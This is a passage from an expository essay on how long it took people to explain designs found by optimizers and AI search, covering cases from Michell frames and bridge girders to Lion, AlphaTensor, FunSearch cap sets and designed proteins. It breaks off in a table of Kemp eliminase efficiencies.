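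In *A discussion on the properties of electrically small self-resonant wire antennas* (2004), Steven Best, an antenna engineer at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared several antennas much smaller than a wavelength, with different shapes and lengths of wire. Those with the same effective height and effective volume had essentially identical resonant properties, whatever the layout of the wire. High Frequency Electronics' *Antenna Behavior* (2006) reports that a second study by Best found the same for antennas with several folded arms, including zigzags, helices and fractals. The magazine concluded that only a larger antenna would perform better, but left open whether this held for other types of antenna.

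Best's rule does not apply to the crooked wires, because Linden's antenna was nearly half a wavelength tall and the rule is about resonance. The Linden and ST5 objectives were mainly about direction and polarization, and two wires could resonate identically yet radiate in different directions.

Optimized antennas are easier to explain when people have chosen the type in advance. Linden also optimized the Yagi, the familiar television antenna with a row of parallel rods, and gained about 1 decibel over conventional versions. The rods had unusual lengths and spacings, but the antenna still worked as a Yagi. Cho, Choo and colleagues (2005) started from an existing idea, a small flat antenna in which the feed passes power to the radiating wire through a magnetic field, and evolved its dimensions. Their paper, *Design of Small Antennas with Inductively Coupled Feed*, also explained how the antennas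 operate with a simple circuit model, so the delay was zero.

### Topology optimization and Michell's frames

Topology optimization, the usual method for optimizing structures, starts with many fewer assumptions about the design. The engineer specifies a region of space, the loads, the supports and the amount of material. The software divides the region into small cells and gives each cell e a density ρₑ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then uses gradients to shift material between cells, looking for the densities that make the structure stiffest, meaning that the given loads do the least work as they deform it.

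Real steel is either there or not, so the software has to discourage densities in between. It does this by setting the stiffness of a cell to

E(ρₑ) = E_void + ρₑᵖ (E_solid − E_void),

where E_void is tiny and p is greater than 1. If p is 3, a half-dense cell uses half the material but has only about an eighth of the stiffness, which is poor value. The benefit of adding a little material to a cell is

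p ρₑᵖ⁻¹ (E_solid − E_void) sₑ,

where sₑ grows with the square of the cell's deformation. The software favours the cells where this benefit is largest, and after hundreds of rounds the results often look like bones or roots.

Engineers first proposed this method in 1988, but part of the explanation for its shapes is much older. In 1904 the Australian engineer A. G. M. Michell published *The limits of economy of material in frame-structures*, on how little material a frame of straight bars needs to carry given loads. Let bar i have length Lᵢ and carry a force Fᵢ, positive in tension and negative in compression. If each bar is just thick enough to stay within the permitted stress σ, the frame's volume is the sum of |Fᵢ|Lᵢ/σ over all its bars.

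Now imagine that the whole of space deforms slightly. The supports stay where they are, and no line anywhere stretches or shrinks by more than a small fraction ε. Let W be the work that the loads would do during this deformation. By a standard result in mechanics, W equals the sum of FᵢeᵢLᵢ for any frame that carries the loads, where eᵢ is the fraction by which bar i stretches. No eᵢ is larger than ε in size, so W is at most ε times the sum of |Fᵢ|Lᵢ. Every possible frame therefore needs a volume of at least

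W/(εσ).

A frame needs exactly this much material if all its tension bars stretch by ε and all its compression bars shrink by ε. The bars must then lie along the directions of greatest stretching and greatest shrinking. These directions are perpendicular, so the best frames contain curved fans and nets whose members cross at right angles.

An engineer whose software produces such a net can therefore look up the reason. For problems like Michell's, with one set of loads and a structure made of bars, the principle came more than 80 years before the optimizer, so the delay for "principle found" is zero.

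In 2016 Sigmund, Aage and Andreassen argued in *On the (non-)optimality of Michell structures* that the stiffest structures usually consist of sheets or closed walls rather than bars, and calculated examples up to 80% stiffer than the best frames. They also found that software can fail to produce such designs if its cells are too coarse to form a thin wall. It would then produce a frame that appears to confirm Michell's theory.

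### A wing and a bridge girder

In 2017, it became practical to optimize large structures using cells fine enough to form thin walls. Aage, Andreassen and colleagues (2017), in *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design*, optimized the inside of a full-size airliner wing with 1.1 billion cells. They estimated that their design would weigh 2–5% less than current wings, saving 40–200 tonnes of fuel per aeroplane each year. They noticed that the internal structure resembled the bone in birds' beaks. This may not be a coincidence, since beaks and wings both have to be stiff and light, but engineers can't use the resemblance to decide where to put ribs.

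Some of the same researchers extended this work to suspension bridges. The road deck of a long suspension bridge is the top of a hollow steel box, the girder, which hangs from vertical cables called hangers. Cross-walls called diaphragms stiffen the box every 4 or 5 metres. Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues (2020) note in *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis* that this design has barely changed in 60 years. For spans beyond 3 km, the bridge's own weight would make up more than 90% of the load.

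Researchers optimized a 25-metre section of bridge girder using the dimensions and loads of Turkey's Osman Gazi Bridge. They fixed the outer shape, the road surface and the points where the hangers attach, and let the software place material anywhere else. The model had 2.1 billion cells, each at most 17 mm across, and the optimization took up to 85 hours on 16,000 processor cores. The resulting design had curved panels instead of straight cross-walls. The panels ran from the deck towards the hangers, supported by trusses and a lengthwise plate.

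This shape was too expensive for any factory to make, so the team looked for the reason behind it. In a conventional girder, the weight of the traffic zigzags through the lengthwise stiffeners and the cross-walls, called diaphragms, before it reaches a hanger. The curved panels carry it there directly. The team used this explanation to design a girder that a steelworks could build. It has six diaphragms per section instead of five, with four of the six curved towards the hangers, and it has lengthwise panels where the hangers attach. In an analysis with ordinary commercial software, it was 12.7% lighter than the original.

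They then adjusted the thickness of the plates, and the saving rose to 28.4%. The plate adjustment accounts for part of this, since an earlier study had saved 13.8% by adjusting the plates of the conventional girder. With the plates adjusted in both designs, the girder with curved diaphragms weighs 71.6% as much as the original and the conventional girder 86.2%, so the curved diaphragms make the girder about 17% lighter. For the Osman Gazi Bridge, the full 28.4% would be 8,200 tonnes of steel in the girder, and a lighter girder also needs smaller cables and towers.

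This design is better explained than most optimized designs. The team had a reason for the shape, used it to predict that a much simpler shape would also save steel, and confirmed the prediction with separate software. That is enough for "mechanism traced" with no delay, although the test was a calculation, and Baandrup and colleagues call the design preliminary and still had to study wind vibration and plate buckling. "Principle found" is more doubtful. An engineer can now curve the diaphragms of another bridge without a supercomputer, but the savings were calculated for only one bridge, and no formula gives the best curve for a different one.

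### A rule for photonic crystals

The same kind of software can design materials that control light. A photonic crystal is a repeating pattern of two materials, such as silicon and air, that blocks light in a range of frequencies called a band gap. Below the gap, light can pass through the crystal in frequency ranges called bands, which physicists number from the lowest. Physicists had looked for the patterns with the widest gaps for twenty years.

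Ole Sigmund, who also worked on the wing and the bridge, and Kristian Hougaard optimized flat patterns for many different gaps. In *Geometric Properties of Optimal Photonic Crystals* (2008), they reported that the results followed a surprisingly simple rule. For a gap between band n and band n + 1, n points divide the repeating unit into n regions, each containing the spots closest to one point. The points are placed to make the average squared distance from a spot to its nearest point as small as possible, which puts each point at the centre of mass of its region. The pattern has a rod with an elliptical cross-section at each point if the light's electric field is perpendicular to the pattern, and walls along the borders between regions if the field lies in the plane of the pattern.

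When the repeating unit allows it, the regions are hexagons, so the pattern is either a triangular array of rods or a honeycomb. Physicists already knew that both were good designs. They also had a rule of thumb that separate rods suit one polarization and connected walls the other. Sigmund and Hougaard's rule added the positions of the rods and walls for any n.

They offered the rule as a conjecture. It summarizes the patterns that their software found, and the software can settle on a good pattern and miss a better one. They also did not derive from Maxwell's equations why average squared distances should matter. Still, anyone can now draw an equally good design without the optimizer, except for choosing the thickness of the rods or walls. So these crystals count as "principle found" with a delay of zero, but on weaker grounds than Michell's frames. Michell proved that no frame can use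 less material, whereas a single pattern with a wider gap would refute the rule for photonic crystals.

Sigmund and Hougaard benefited from having a family of designs to compare. A single optimized crystal with seven rods would have looked like an arbitrary arrangement. Miller's group likewise found the ripple adder by comparing many evolved circuits. Linden's antennas also formed a family, but they showed no visible common pattern.

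### Wireless chips in minutes

Engineers at Princeton and their colleagues have made designs that look even less orderly than Linden's wires. High-frequency wireless chips contain flat metal structures that combine, filter and match signals. Designers normally choose these from a stock of regular shapes, such as lines, loops and coils, and adjust their dimensions. In 2024 Karahan, Liu and colleagues described a method that can instead fill an area with almost any pattern of metal. They trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would affect signals at each of its connections, which is much faster than solving Maxwell's equations every time. A search then uses the network to score large numbers of patterns. The method produces a design in minutes, and the team built and measured several working circuits.

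The patterns look like random blotches. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said in Princeton's announcement that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". He was commenting on how the new layouts look, not reporting a failed attempt to analyze one. Simulation can show the current in every part of the metal, and an engineer could remove one patch at a time to see what changes, as Thompson did with logic cells. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of any Princeton layout, so they are classed as "verified". Because only about two years have passed, the lack of an explanation is weak evidence that they will remain unexplained.

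Engineers may not miss having an explanation, because they know what the structure does to signals at each connection and can treat it as a sealed part with a data sheet. The speed of the method also discourages analysis. The bridge team had to work out what mattered in its design because it had only one shape, which had taken days on a supercomputer and couldn't be built without simplification. A chip factory, however, can print an irregular shape as easily as a coil, and an engineer who needs a slightly different one can run the search again within a few hours.

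### Measuring the distance from the best possible

Theory can also set a limit that no design can beat, which lets an engineer judge how good a design is without knowing how it works. For small antennas, physicists have calculated the lowest possible Q for any antenna that fits inside a given shape. Q is a number that compares the energy stored around the antenna with the energy it loses in each cycle. A high Q means the antenna works only in a narrow band of frequencies.

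In *The Quality Factor of the Folded Cylindrical Helix*, Best used conventional methods to design a helix whose Q is very close to the limit for a cylinder. No optimizer could find an antenna with a much better Q for that space, whatever the shape of the wire. In *Comparing electrically small folded conical and spherical helix antennas*, a genetic algorithm searched among folded helices and produced one close to a spherical helix, a shape that engineers already used. When a search result matches theory like this, there is probably little left to discover about the shape.

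Nobody has worked out the best possible score for the ST5 antenna's objective, which combined gain in many directions, polarization and reflected power at two frequencies. The bent wire may be close to a limit that a much simpler wire could also reach, or it may rely on an effect that would be useful elsewhere, and its flight record is consistent with both possibilities.

A limit also holds only for the designs that its proof covers. An engineer in 2010 who found that an optimized frame matched Michell's minimum exactly could have correctly concluded that no other frame of bars would be better, but the same steel rolled into thin walls could have been considerably stiffer.

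## Algorithms and proofs found by search before 2026

An algorithm or a proof is a text, so it has no hidden physical properties that could affect how it works. People usually find out why it works by deriving the same result from something they already understood, and the delay is the time between the discovery and that derivation.

### Lion, a rule for training neural networks

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. The usual rule for these adjustments was AdamW, which people had designed by hand. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang et al., 2023) described a new rule called Lion that an evolutionary search at Google had found. Researchers also call such rules optimizers, but here "optimizer" means the search that found the rule.

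The search began with copies of AdamW. It inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time, and scored each program by how well it trained a small network. About 70% of the statements in the evolved programs had no effect. After software had removed these, the winning program still contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and some roundabout arithmetic. The cosine did nothing, because the program overwrote its result before using it. The team deleted the arcsine and a clipping step because networks trained just as well without them. Three more statements squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by it, which leaves only the number's sign. That left three lines:

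c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

x ← x − η(sign(c) + λx)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here x is a weight, and g is its gradient, the rate at which the error would grow if x increased. The momentum m is a running average of past gradients, and η sets the size of the step. By default β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. The term λx, called weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero. Apart from this decay, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, however large or small its gradient.

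On one image-recognition task, networks trained with Lion matched AdamW's accuracy with as little as a fifth of the computation, though on some large language and image-text datasets the two did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues at Google suggested that taking the sign of each update adds noise, which stops a network from fitting its training examples too closely. In support, they noted that one network trained with Lion made more errors on the training images than one trained with AdamW, but fewer on new images.

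A mathematical account followed in October 2023, eight months after Lion. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, showed that Lion looks for the lowest error among networks whose weights all lie between −1/λ and 1/λ. Part of the argument takes only a line of algebra. Suppose a weight x is above 1/λ. Even if the sign term pushes it up, its next value is at most

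(1 − ηλ)x + η = 1/λ + (1 − ηλ)(x − 1/λ),

so the excess over 1/λ shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step. A weight inside the limits can't leave them, by the same calculation.

Showing that Lion then reduces the error is harder, because momentum can temporarily increase it. For an idealized version with infinitely small steps, the Texas team found a quantity that never rises: the error plus a positive multiple of the sum, over all weights, of |m| + λxm. No term of that sum can be negative while the weights are inside the limits. A term is zero only if the weight's momentum is zero or the weight is already at the limit its momentum pushes it towards. The team found this quantity by working backwards from inequalities they wanted it to satisfy, "with some guesswork".

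The team tested the theory on an image-recognition network. According to the theory, the weights should end up between −0.1 and 0.1 with λ = 10, and they did within about 200 steps. With λ = 0, they kept growing. These results are enough to classify the case as "mechanism traced".

Sfyraki and Wang (2025), in *Lions and Muons*, connected the rule to a much older one. The Frank–Wolfe method, published in 1956, minimizes a function over a limited region. At each step it finds the point of the region that looks best according to the gradient, and moves part of the way there. If the limits are −1/λ and 1/λ for every weight, the best-looking point is a corner of the region, with each weight at −sign(c)/λ. Moving a fraction ηλ of the way from x to that corner gives

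x + ηλ(−sign(c)/λ − x) = x − η(sign(c) + λx),

which is Lion's second line. The Texas team had already noted that Lion without momentum is a Frank–Wolfe method, and Sfyraki and Wang proved the match for the full rule. Anyone who knows the old method can now write Lion down without a search, so "principle found" took two years and four months on a strict reading.

Researchers put the explanation to use about as quickly. Sfyraki and Wang used the connection to design new versions of Lion that cope better with occasional extreme gradients. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) applied the Texas team's method to Muon, a human-designed training rule.

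### Fewer multiplications for matrices

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, or grids of numbers, in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen did it with seven multiplications but more additions. The entries can themselves be matrices, so applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

In October 2022 DeepMind announced that AlphaTensor, a program trained by reinforcement learning, had found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The scheme works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor also reduced the count for 5 × 5 matrices in that arithmetic from 98 to 96. The same month, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer announced a 5 × 5 scheme with 95. Their paper *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022) explained in December how they had found it.

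For each product, such a scheme multiplies a sum a of entries from the first matrix by a sum b of entries from the second, then adds the result to a set c of entries in the answer. Suppose two products share the factor a, so that the scheme adds ab to c and ab′ to c′. It could instead add a(b + b′) to c, and add ab′ to c′ while subtracting it from c. This change, called a flip, leaves the answer and the number of products the same. After many flips, two products may share both factors, and the scheme then needs to calculate only one of them.

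Kauers and Moosbauer started from the schoolbook method and made flips at random. For 3 × 3 matrices, more than 95% of their ten-million-step walks reduced the number of products from 27 to 23, the record since 1976. For 5 × 5 matrices, they got down only to 97 products from the schoolbook method, but reached 95 within seconds when they started from AlphaTensor's scheme. They also collected more than 100,000 different 4 × 4 schemes with 47 products, none of which could be adapted even to arithmetic modulo 4.

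"Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication" describes its random-walk method as a new explanation for why Strassen's algorithm exists, since a path of eight steps leads to it from the schoolbook method. The path does show that the algorithm can be found without a flash of insight. But a random walk is another optimizer, and it doesn't explain why 4 × 4 matrices should need 47 products rather than 46, or why the saving depends on using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

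The test for "mechanism traced" is also too weak for matrix schemes. Anyone can expand the 47 products in AlphaTensor's scheme, see which terms cancel, and predict exactly which entries would be wrong if a given product were left out. The scheme therefore passed the test on the day it appeared, although nobody understood much about it. For algebraic identities, "principle found" is the grade worth measuring, and AlphaTensor's scheme doesn't seem to have reached it after four years.

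In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications. The scheme works for ordinary numbers but needs complex numbers in its intermediate steps. About a month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed the complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They also noted that a similar result had appeared before AlphaEvolve's.

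Dumas and colleagues used the fact that AB = (AU)(U⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix U. Inserting such matrices turns one valid scheme into another with the same number of products. Some of these changes only reorder AlphaEvolve's 48 products. Dumas and colleagues found a group of 32 such symmetries and showed that it generates the whole scheme from two products, turning one into a set of 16 and the other into a set of 32. To remove the complex numbers from the scheme, they therefore only needed to find a change that removed them from those two products and from the four symmetries that generate the rest.

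This makes the scheme much shorter to describe, and nobody seems to have done as much for AlphaTensor's. But Dumas and colleagues write that the origins of such symmetries "remain unclear". Nobody could have derived the two starting products from theory, so the scheme does not qualify as "principle found".

People have kept improving it. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) offers a version with better accuracy, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) cuts the additions and other cheap operations to 204, without reporting a measured speed-up. (How the cost grows for very large matrices is a separate question, which an AI proof settled in 2026.)

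### FunSearch and the cap sets

A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line. Lines wrap around, so three different points are in a line if their coordinates in each position add up to a multiple of 3. Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112 points.

In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a method in which a language model rewrites a short program and an evaluator keeps the versions that build the largest sets. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024).

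The FunSearch team could read the programs as well as the lists of points. According to *X-evolve* (2025), one program revealed a symmetry in the admissible sets that mathematicians use to build cap sets in very high dimensions. The team then searched only among symmetric sets, which are far fewer. The largest cap set in n dimensions grows at least as fast as Cⁿ, and this search raised the best proven value of C from 2.2180 to 2.2202. Reading the code helped immediately, but the team still needed the optimizer to use what they had learned.

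Almost three years after the 512-point set was announced, Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, derived it from Hill's cap, a classical 112-point set in six dimensions. The FunSearch team had given an explicit recipe for their set and discussed how it relates to Hill's, but Holden found a general rule.

Write −1 for 2 and sort Hill's points by their last two coordinates. The central slice, where both are 0, has 16 points. The other 96 points form eight slices, and opposite slices such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are identical, so there are only four to keep track of. They contain 48 points between them. Holden replaces the last two coordinates with four new ones, which gives 81 positions for slices instead of nine. A copy of the central slice goes to each of the eight positions with exactly one nonzero coordinate. The first outer slice goes to the eight positions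 where only the first coordinate is 0, the second to those where only the second is 0, and so on. The total is

8 × 16 + 8 × 48 = 512.

No three points in the new set are in line. Three points at the same position can't be, since each slice is itself a cap set. The only other possibility is three different positions whose coordinates add up to zero. These must hold either one central slice and two copies of the same outer slice, or three different outer slices. Hill's cap also has those slices at positions that add up to zero, so a line in the new set would mean a line in Hill's cap, which has none.

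The same construction works for any cap set with this mirror symmetry. If the set has s points, c of them in the central slice, the construction gives a cap set with 4(s + c) points in two more dimensions. Holden applied it to a known set with s = 236 and c = 40 and got 1,104 points in nine dimensions, beating the previous record of 1,082. Because the rule reproduces the machine's design and also improves a different record, it is one of the clearest cases of "principle found" in this subject. Holden did have help from an AI, using OpenAI's Codex for computational exploration, coding and work on the manuscript.

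Mathematicians have also improved on FunSearch's other result. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) raises the lower bound on C to 2.2292, an improvement several times larger than FunSearch's.

### The Robbins conjecture

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that three equations are enough to define it. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum do not matter. The third is

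n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x,

where + behaves like "or" and n like "not". Robbins could not prove this, and neither could Alfred Tarski and Tarski's students. In October 1996 EQP, a theorem prover written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after running for eight days.

People did much of the work behind EQP's proof. Steve Winker had already proved by hand that it was enough to show that some c and d always exist for which c + d = c, and EQP proved this. McCune made many runs, looking at the output and adjusting the settings. He wrote in a statement reprinted by Mathesis Universalis (1997) that it was "not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button".

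EQP's proof was hard to follow because it substituted long, unintuitive expressions into the equations. By January 1997, about three months after the proof was found, *Proof of Robbins' Conjecture* (Fitelson, 1997) had used Mathematica to work through it in steps that a person could follow. Readers could still be left wondering why each step was taken. *The Robbins problem* (Kauffman, 2001) rewrote the problem in a different notation and argued that this made the proof accessible to people. If so, part of the difficulty lay in how EQP's proof was written rather than in its ideas. Allen Mann's 2003 version was clear enough for *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (Doty, 2010) to turn it into a proof that a computer could check.

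### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer checked cases for an argument that people had devised, whereas EQP produced the argument itself. Nobody has found a proof that avoids this kind of case checking.

If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest regions. Certain patterns of regions, which mathematicians call reducible, cannot occur in this smallest map. For example, it cannot contain a region with three neighbours, because the rest of the map, being smaller, could be coloured with four colours, and the region could then take a colour its neighbours don't use. If every map contains at least one reducible pattern, no such smallest map can exist, and the four-colour theorem is true.

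There is a general reason to expect such patterns. If each region gets a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours, Euler's formula implies that the average score is positive, so some regions must have fewer than six neighbours. Mathematicians can narrow down which patterns must appear by moving scores between nearby regions according to fixed rules. But the resulting list of patterns is long, and checking that each one is reducible means following many possible colourings.

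Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem used a list of 1,482 patterns. In 1997 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas reduced the list to 633, and Georges Gonthier later produced a formal proof in which a computer checks every step. Formal checking removed the doubt about mistakes, but the proof still relied on the cases. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* that every correct proof still depends on a computer to check cases. Their own list has more than 8,200 patterns because they prove a stronger result, that large maps contain many separate reducible patterns, including in areas where the smoothed-out score is zero. This lets them colour maps much faster.

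People have therefore learned more about why the four color theorem is true, but are no closer to a proof that a person could check alone. Inoue and colleagues don't consider this a defect. They use a computer wherever its code is easier to understand than a hand analysis, and intend people to read everything else. On that view, the theorem already had an explanation in 1976. If an explanation has to replace the case-checking, the theorem still lacks one after 50 years.

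### Quick cases and slow ones

| Result | First report | Later account | Delay | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | February 2023 | October 2023 | 8 months | The problem that the rule solves |
| Lion | February 2023 | June 2025 | 2 years 4 months | A derivation from a method of 1956 |
| AlphaTensor's 47 products | October 2022 | December 2022 | 2 months | A simple way to reach such schemes, but no reason for 47 |
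| AlphaEvolve's 48 products | May 2025 | June 2025 | 1 month | Two products and a symmetry group that give the rest |
| FunSearch's 512 points | December 2023 | November 2026 | 2 years 11 months | A general rule and a new record |
| Robbins proof | October 1996 | January 1997 | 3 months | Every step worked out |
| Robbins proof | October 1996 | 2001 | 4 to 5 years | A notation that people find easier |
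| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | None without a large case check | At least 50 years | |

Short results are easier to explain, but length matters less than one might expect. The Lion optimizer takes only three lines, yet a theory of it came eight months later. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication scheme can be reduced to two products and a list of symmetries, but it is still unexplained.

A symmetry helps explain a design if it connects the design to something people already know. Holden's mirror symmetry led to Hill's cap, which mathematicians had studied for decades. The symmetries of AlphaEvolve's scheme have not led to anything comparable, since there is little theory about how many products a small matrix multiplication needs. When Kauers and Moosbauer wrote, mathematicians did not know whether multiplying 3 × 3 matrices needs 19 products, 23 or something in between.

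The clearest explanations here all relied on older work, just as explanations of optimized structures relied on Michell's frames. Already having the right theory was not enough, though. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm was 67 years old when Lion appeared, but someone still had to notice that the two matched.

Lion also benefits from a selection effect. The Google team chose it partly for its simplicity, then pruned it by hand. Their search found other training rules that worked, but these have attracted far less attention. The time it took to explain Lion may be more typical of rules that people pick because they look understandable than of what such searches usually find.

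### Whether the derivation is why the search succeeded

The constrained-optimization theory explains where Lion's weights end up, but not why Lion outscored AdamW during the search. There is reason to doubt that the limits on the weights contributed much. AdamW already used weight decay, so the search did not invent it. The winning program used λ = 0.4602, which allows weights up to about 2.2 in magnitude. Most weights in a neural network are far smaller than that, so the limits probably rarely affected training.

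*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) instead attributes the benefit of using only the sign to how it handles extreme gradients. Gradients come from small samples of the training data, and a few are wildly wrong. A rule that uses only the sign takes a step of the same size however extreme the gradient is, so one bad sample does little damage. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) gives some support for the importance of the sign, since its separate evolutionary search also arrived at sign-based updates, though it kept other parts of Adam that Lion lacks. Both theories could be true of Lion, along with the Google team's idea about noise. Nobody seems to have tested which one accounts for Lion's success by repeating the search without weight decay, or with the extreme gradients removed, to see whether a sign-based rule still comes out best.

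Holden's derivation has the same limitation. It proves that the 512-point set exists and shows how to build it, but nothing suggests that FunSearch's language model used anything like Hill's slices. The flip-graph work explains its design least well but is the most informative about why a search could succeed. AlphaTensor could have found any of more than 100,000 schemes of 47 products.

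## Designed proteins and the test of building better ones

Mathematicians could settle whether Holden's account of the 512-point cap set was right by checking the proof, but biochemists seldom have such a conclusive test. They can usually suggest several reasons why a protein works, and one of the best ways to choose between them is to build a protein that should work better if one of them is correct.

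### What the software optimizes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, which come in 20 common kinds. In water, the chain folds into a compact shape. Oily parts gather in the core, and hydrogen bonds hold stretches of the chain in helices or side by side in flat sheets. The folded shape is usually the one with the lowest free energy.

Protein designers reverse the problem. They choose a shape and search for a sequence that will fold into it. Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, starts with random residues and changes one at a time. It always accepts a change that lowers the calculated energy, and sometimes accepts one that raises it, so that the search does not get stuck. The energy includes terms for hydrogen bonds and for contact with water. It also includes a term for each pair of atoms,

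ε[(r₀/r)¹² − 2(r₀/r)⁶],

where r is the distance between them. This term is lowest at the ideal distance r₀ and rises steeply if the atoms overlap, so the search favours tightly packed cores.

Because the objective is a physical theory, it partly explains each design by predicting that the sequence suits the shape. But the objective covers only the finished shape, not how the chain folds into it, and a successful laboratory test doesn't show that either.

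### Top7

*Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy* (Kuhlman, Dantas and colleagues, 2003) described Top7, a 93-residue protein with a fold that nobody had found in nature. Rosetta first built 172 rough backbones from a sketch, but even the best sequences fitted them poorly, so the team alternated between choosing a sequence for the backbone and adjusting the backbone to suit the sequence. The backbone moved by about 1.1 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), yet 69% of the residues changed. The real protein's backbone matched the final model to within 1.2 ångströms on average.

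Top7 kept its shape at 98 °C. Unfolding it at room temperature takes 13.2 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4.6 for protein L, a natural protein about two-thirds as long. If every molecule is either folded or unfolded, the unfolded share is

1/(1 + e^(ΔG/RT)),

where ΔG is the unfolding energy and RT is about 0.59. That works out at roughly one molecule in 2,000 for protein L and one in five billion for Top7.

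The Advanced Light Source (2024), an X-ray facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes Top7 as "a strong validation" of scientists' understanding of protein energetics. That is fair for the finished shape, but Top7 does not fold like small natural proteins, which usually fold cooperatively (all at once, with no half-folded stage). Scalley-Kim and Baker (2004), in *Characterization of the Folding Energy Landscapes of Computer Generated Proteins*, found that Top7 folds in a more complicated way. Watters and colleagues (2007), in *The highly cooperative folding of small naturally occurring proteins*, then identified at least three folding phases, a wrongly folded form that persists, and fragments that are stable on their own. Bacteria that make Top7 also accumulate a 49-residue piece of it, according to the online encyclopedia Proteopedia. The two-state formula is therefore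 only a rough guide for Top7.

Watters and colleagues concluded that cooperative folding is a product of natural selection, which Top7 never went through. Selection plausibly favours it because half-folded proteins tend to clump together. But this does not explain what in Top7 causes its odd folding, and researchers have proposed two answers.

One explanation for why Top7 does not fold in one step is the arrangement of its helices and strands. Neelamraju and colleagues (2018), in *Energy Landscape of the Designed Protein Top7*, used a simplified simulation that removes most other obstacles to folding, and still found more traps for Top7 than for a similar natural protein. The other explanation is packing. In simulations by Yadahalli, Jayanthi and Gosavi (2022), in *A Method for Assessing the Robustness of Protein Structures*, one half of Top7 is better packed than the other and folds first.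 Some versions with residues shuffled along the same backbone folded in one step, so the arrangement cannot be the whole cause in their model.

They also list six mutations that should even out the packing. Making the mutated protein would be a direct test, but more than 18 years after Top7 was first reported, they knew of no published version that folds cooperatively.

More recent evidence makes natural selection look less essential to cooperative folding. In *Large-scale discovery, analysis and design of protein energy landscapes*, Ferrari, Dixit and colleagues (2026) measured how readily parts of 3,590 stable natural and designed proteins unfold while the rest stays folded. One designed family was among the two most cooperative, and cooperativity varied more within families than between them. These proteins have at most 64 residues, so the larger Top7 may be harder to get right.

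Even the reason for Top7's stability is uncertain. Yadahalli and colleagues describe an experiment on another Rosetta design in which researchers replaced up to ten large core residues with the smaller residue valine without reducing the protein's stability. If tight packing were the main source of stability, these replacements should have reduced it. Top7 therefore remains classed as "verified", although its designers predicted its shape almost atom by atom.

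### The first Kemp eliminases

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Designers have spent nearly two decades on one reaction, the Kemp elimination, in which a base pulls a hydrogen nucleus off a small molecule and opens one of its rings. No known natural enzyme evolved for this reaction, so designers have none to copy. The chemistry is simple but hard to speed up. An enzyme has to stabilize the transition state, the fleeting arrangement partway through the reaction, more than it stabilizes the starting molecule, and in this reaction the two are very similar, as Gutierrez-Rus and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enzyme Enhancement Through Computational Stability Design Targeting NMR-Determined Catalytic Hotspots*.

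Designers usually begin with a theozyme, an ideal arrangement of a few catalytic residues around the transition state. Software then searches existing proteins for places where this arrangement fits, as Lauko and colleagues describe in *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (2025). In 2008 Röthlisberger, Baker and colleagues reported Kemp eliminases that they had designed this way. Only eight of their 59 designs worked, according to *Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering* (2012).

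Two numbers describe how well an enzyme works. Its turnover, k_cat, is the number of molecules of its substrate (the substance it acts on) that one enzyme molecule converts per second when substrate is plentiful. Its efficiency is k_cat/K_M, where K_M is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme reaches half its top speed. When substrate is scarce, each enzyme molecule's rate is the efficiency multiplied by the substrate concentration.

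The enzymes designed in 2008 were slow, so biochemists improved them by directed evolution. In this method, they make many mutated copies of an enzyme's gene, measure how well the resulting enzymes work, and use the best as parents for the next round. Directed evolution is also an optimizer, with measured activity as its objective. Like Thompson's search, it scores physical objects, so it can exploit effects that design software leaves out.

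| Enzyme | Year | Method | Efficiency (M⁻¹ s⁻¹) | Turnover (s⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KE07 | 2008 | Computer design | 12 | |
| KE07, improved | 2008 | Directed evolution | 2,600 | |
| KE59 | 2008 | Computer design | 163 | |
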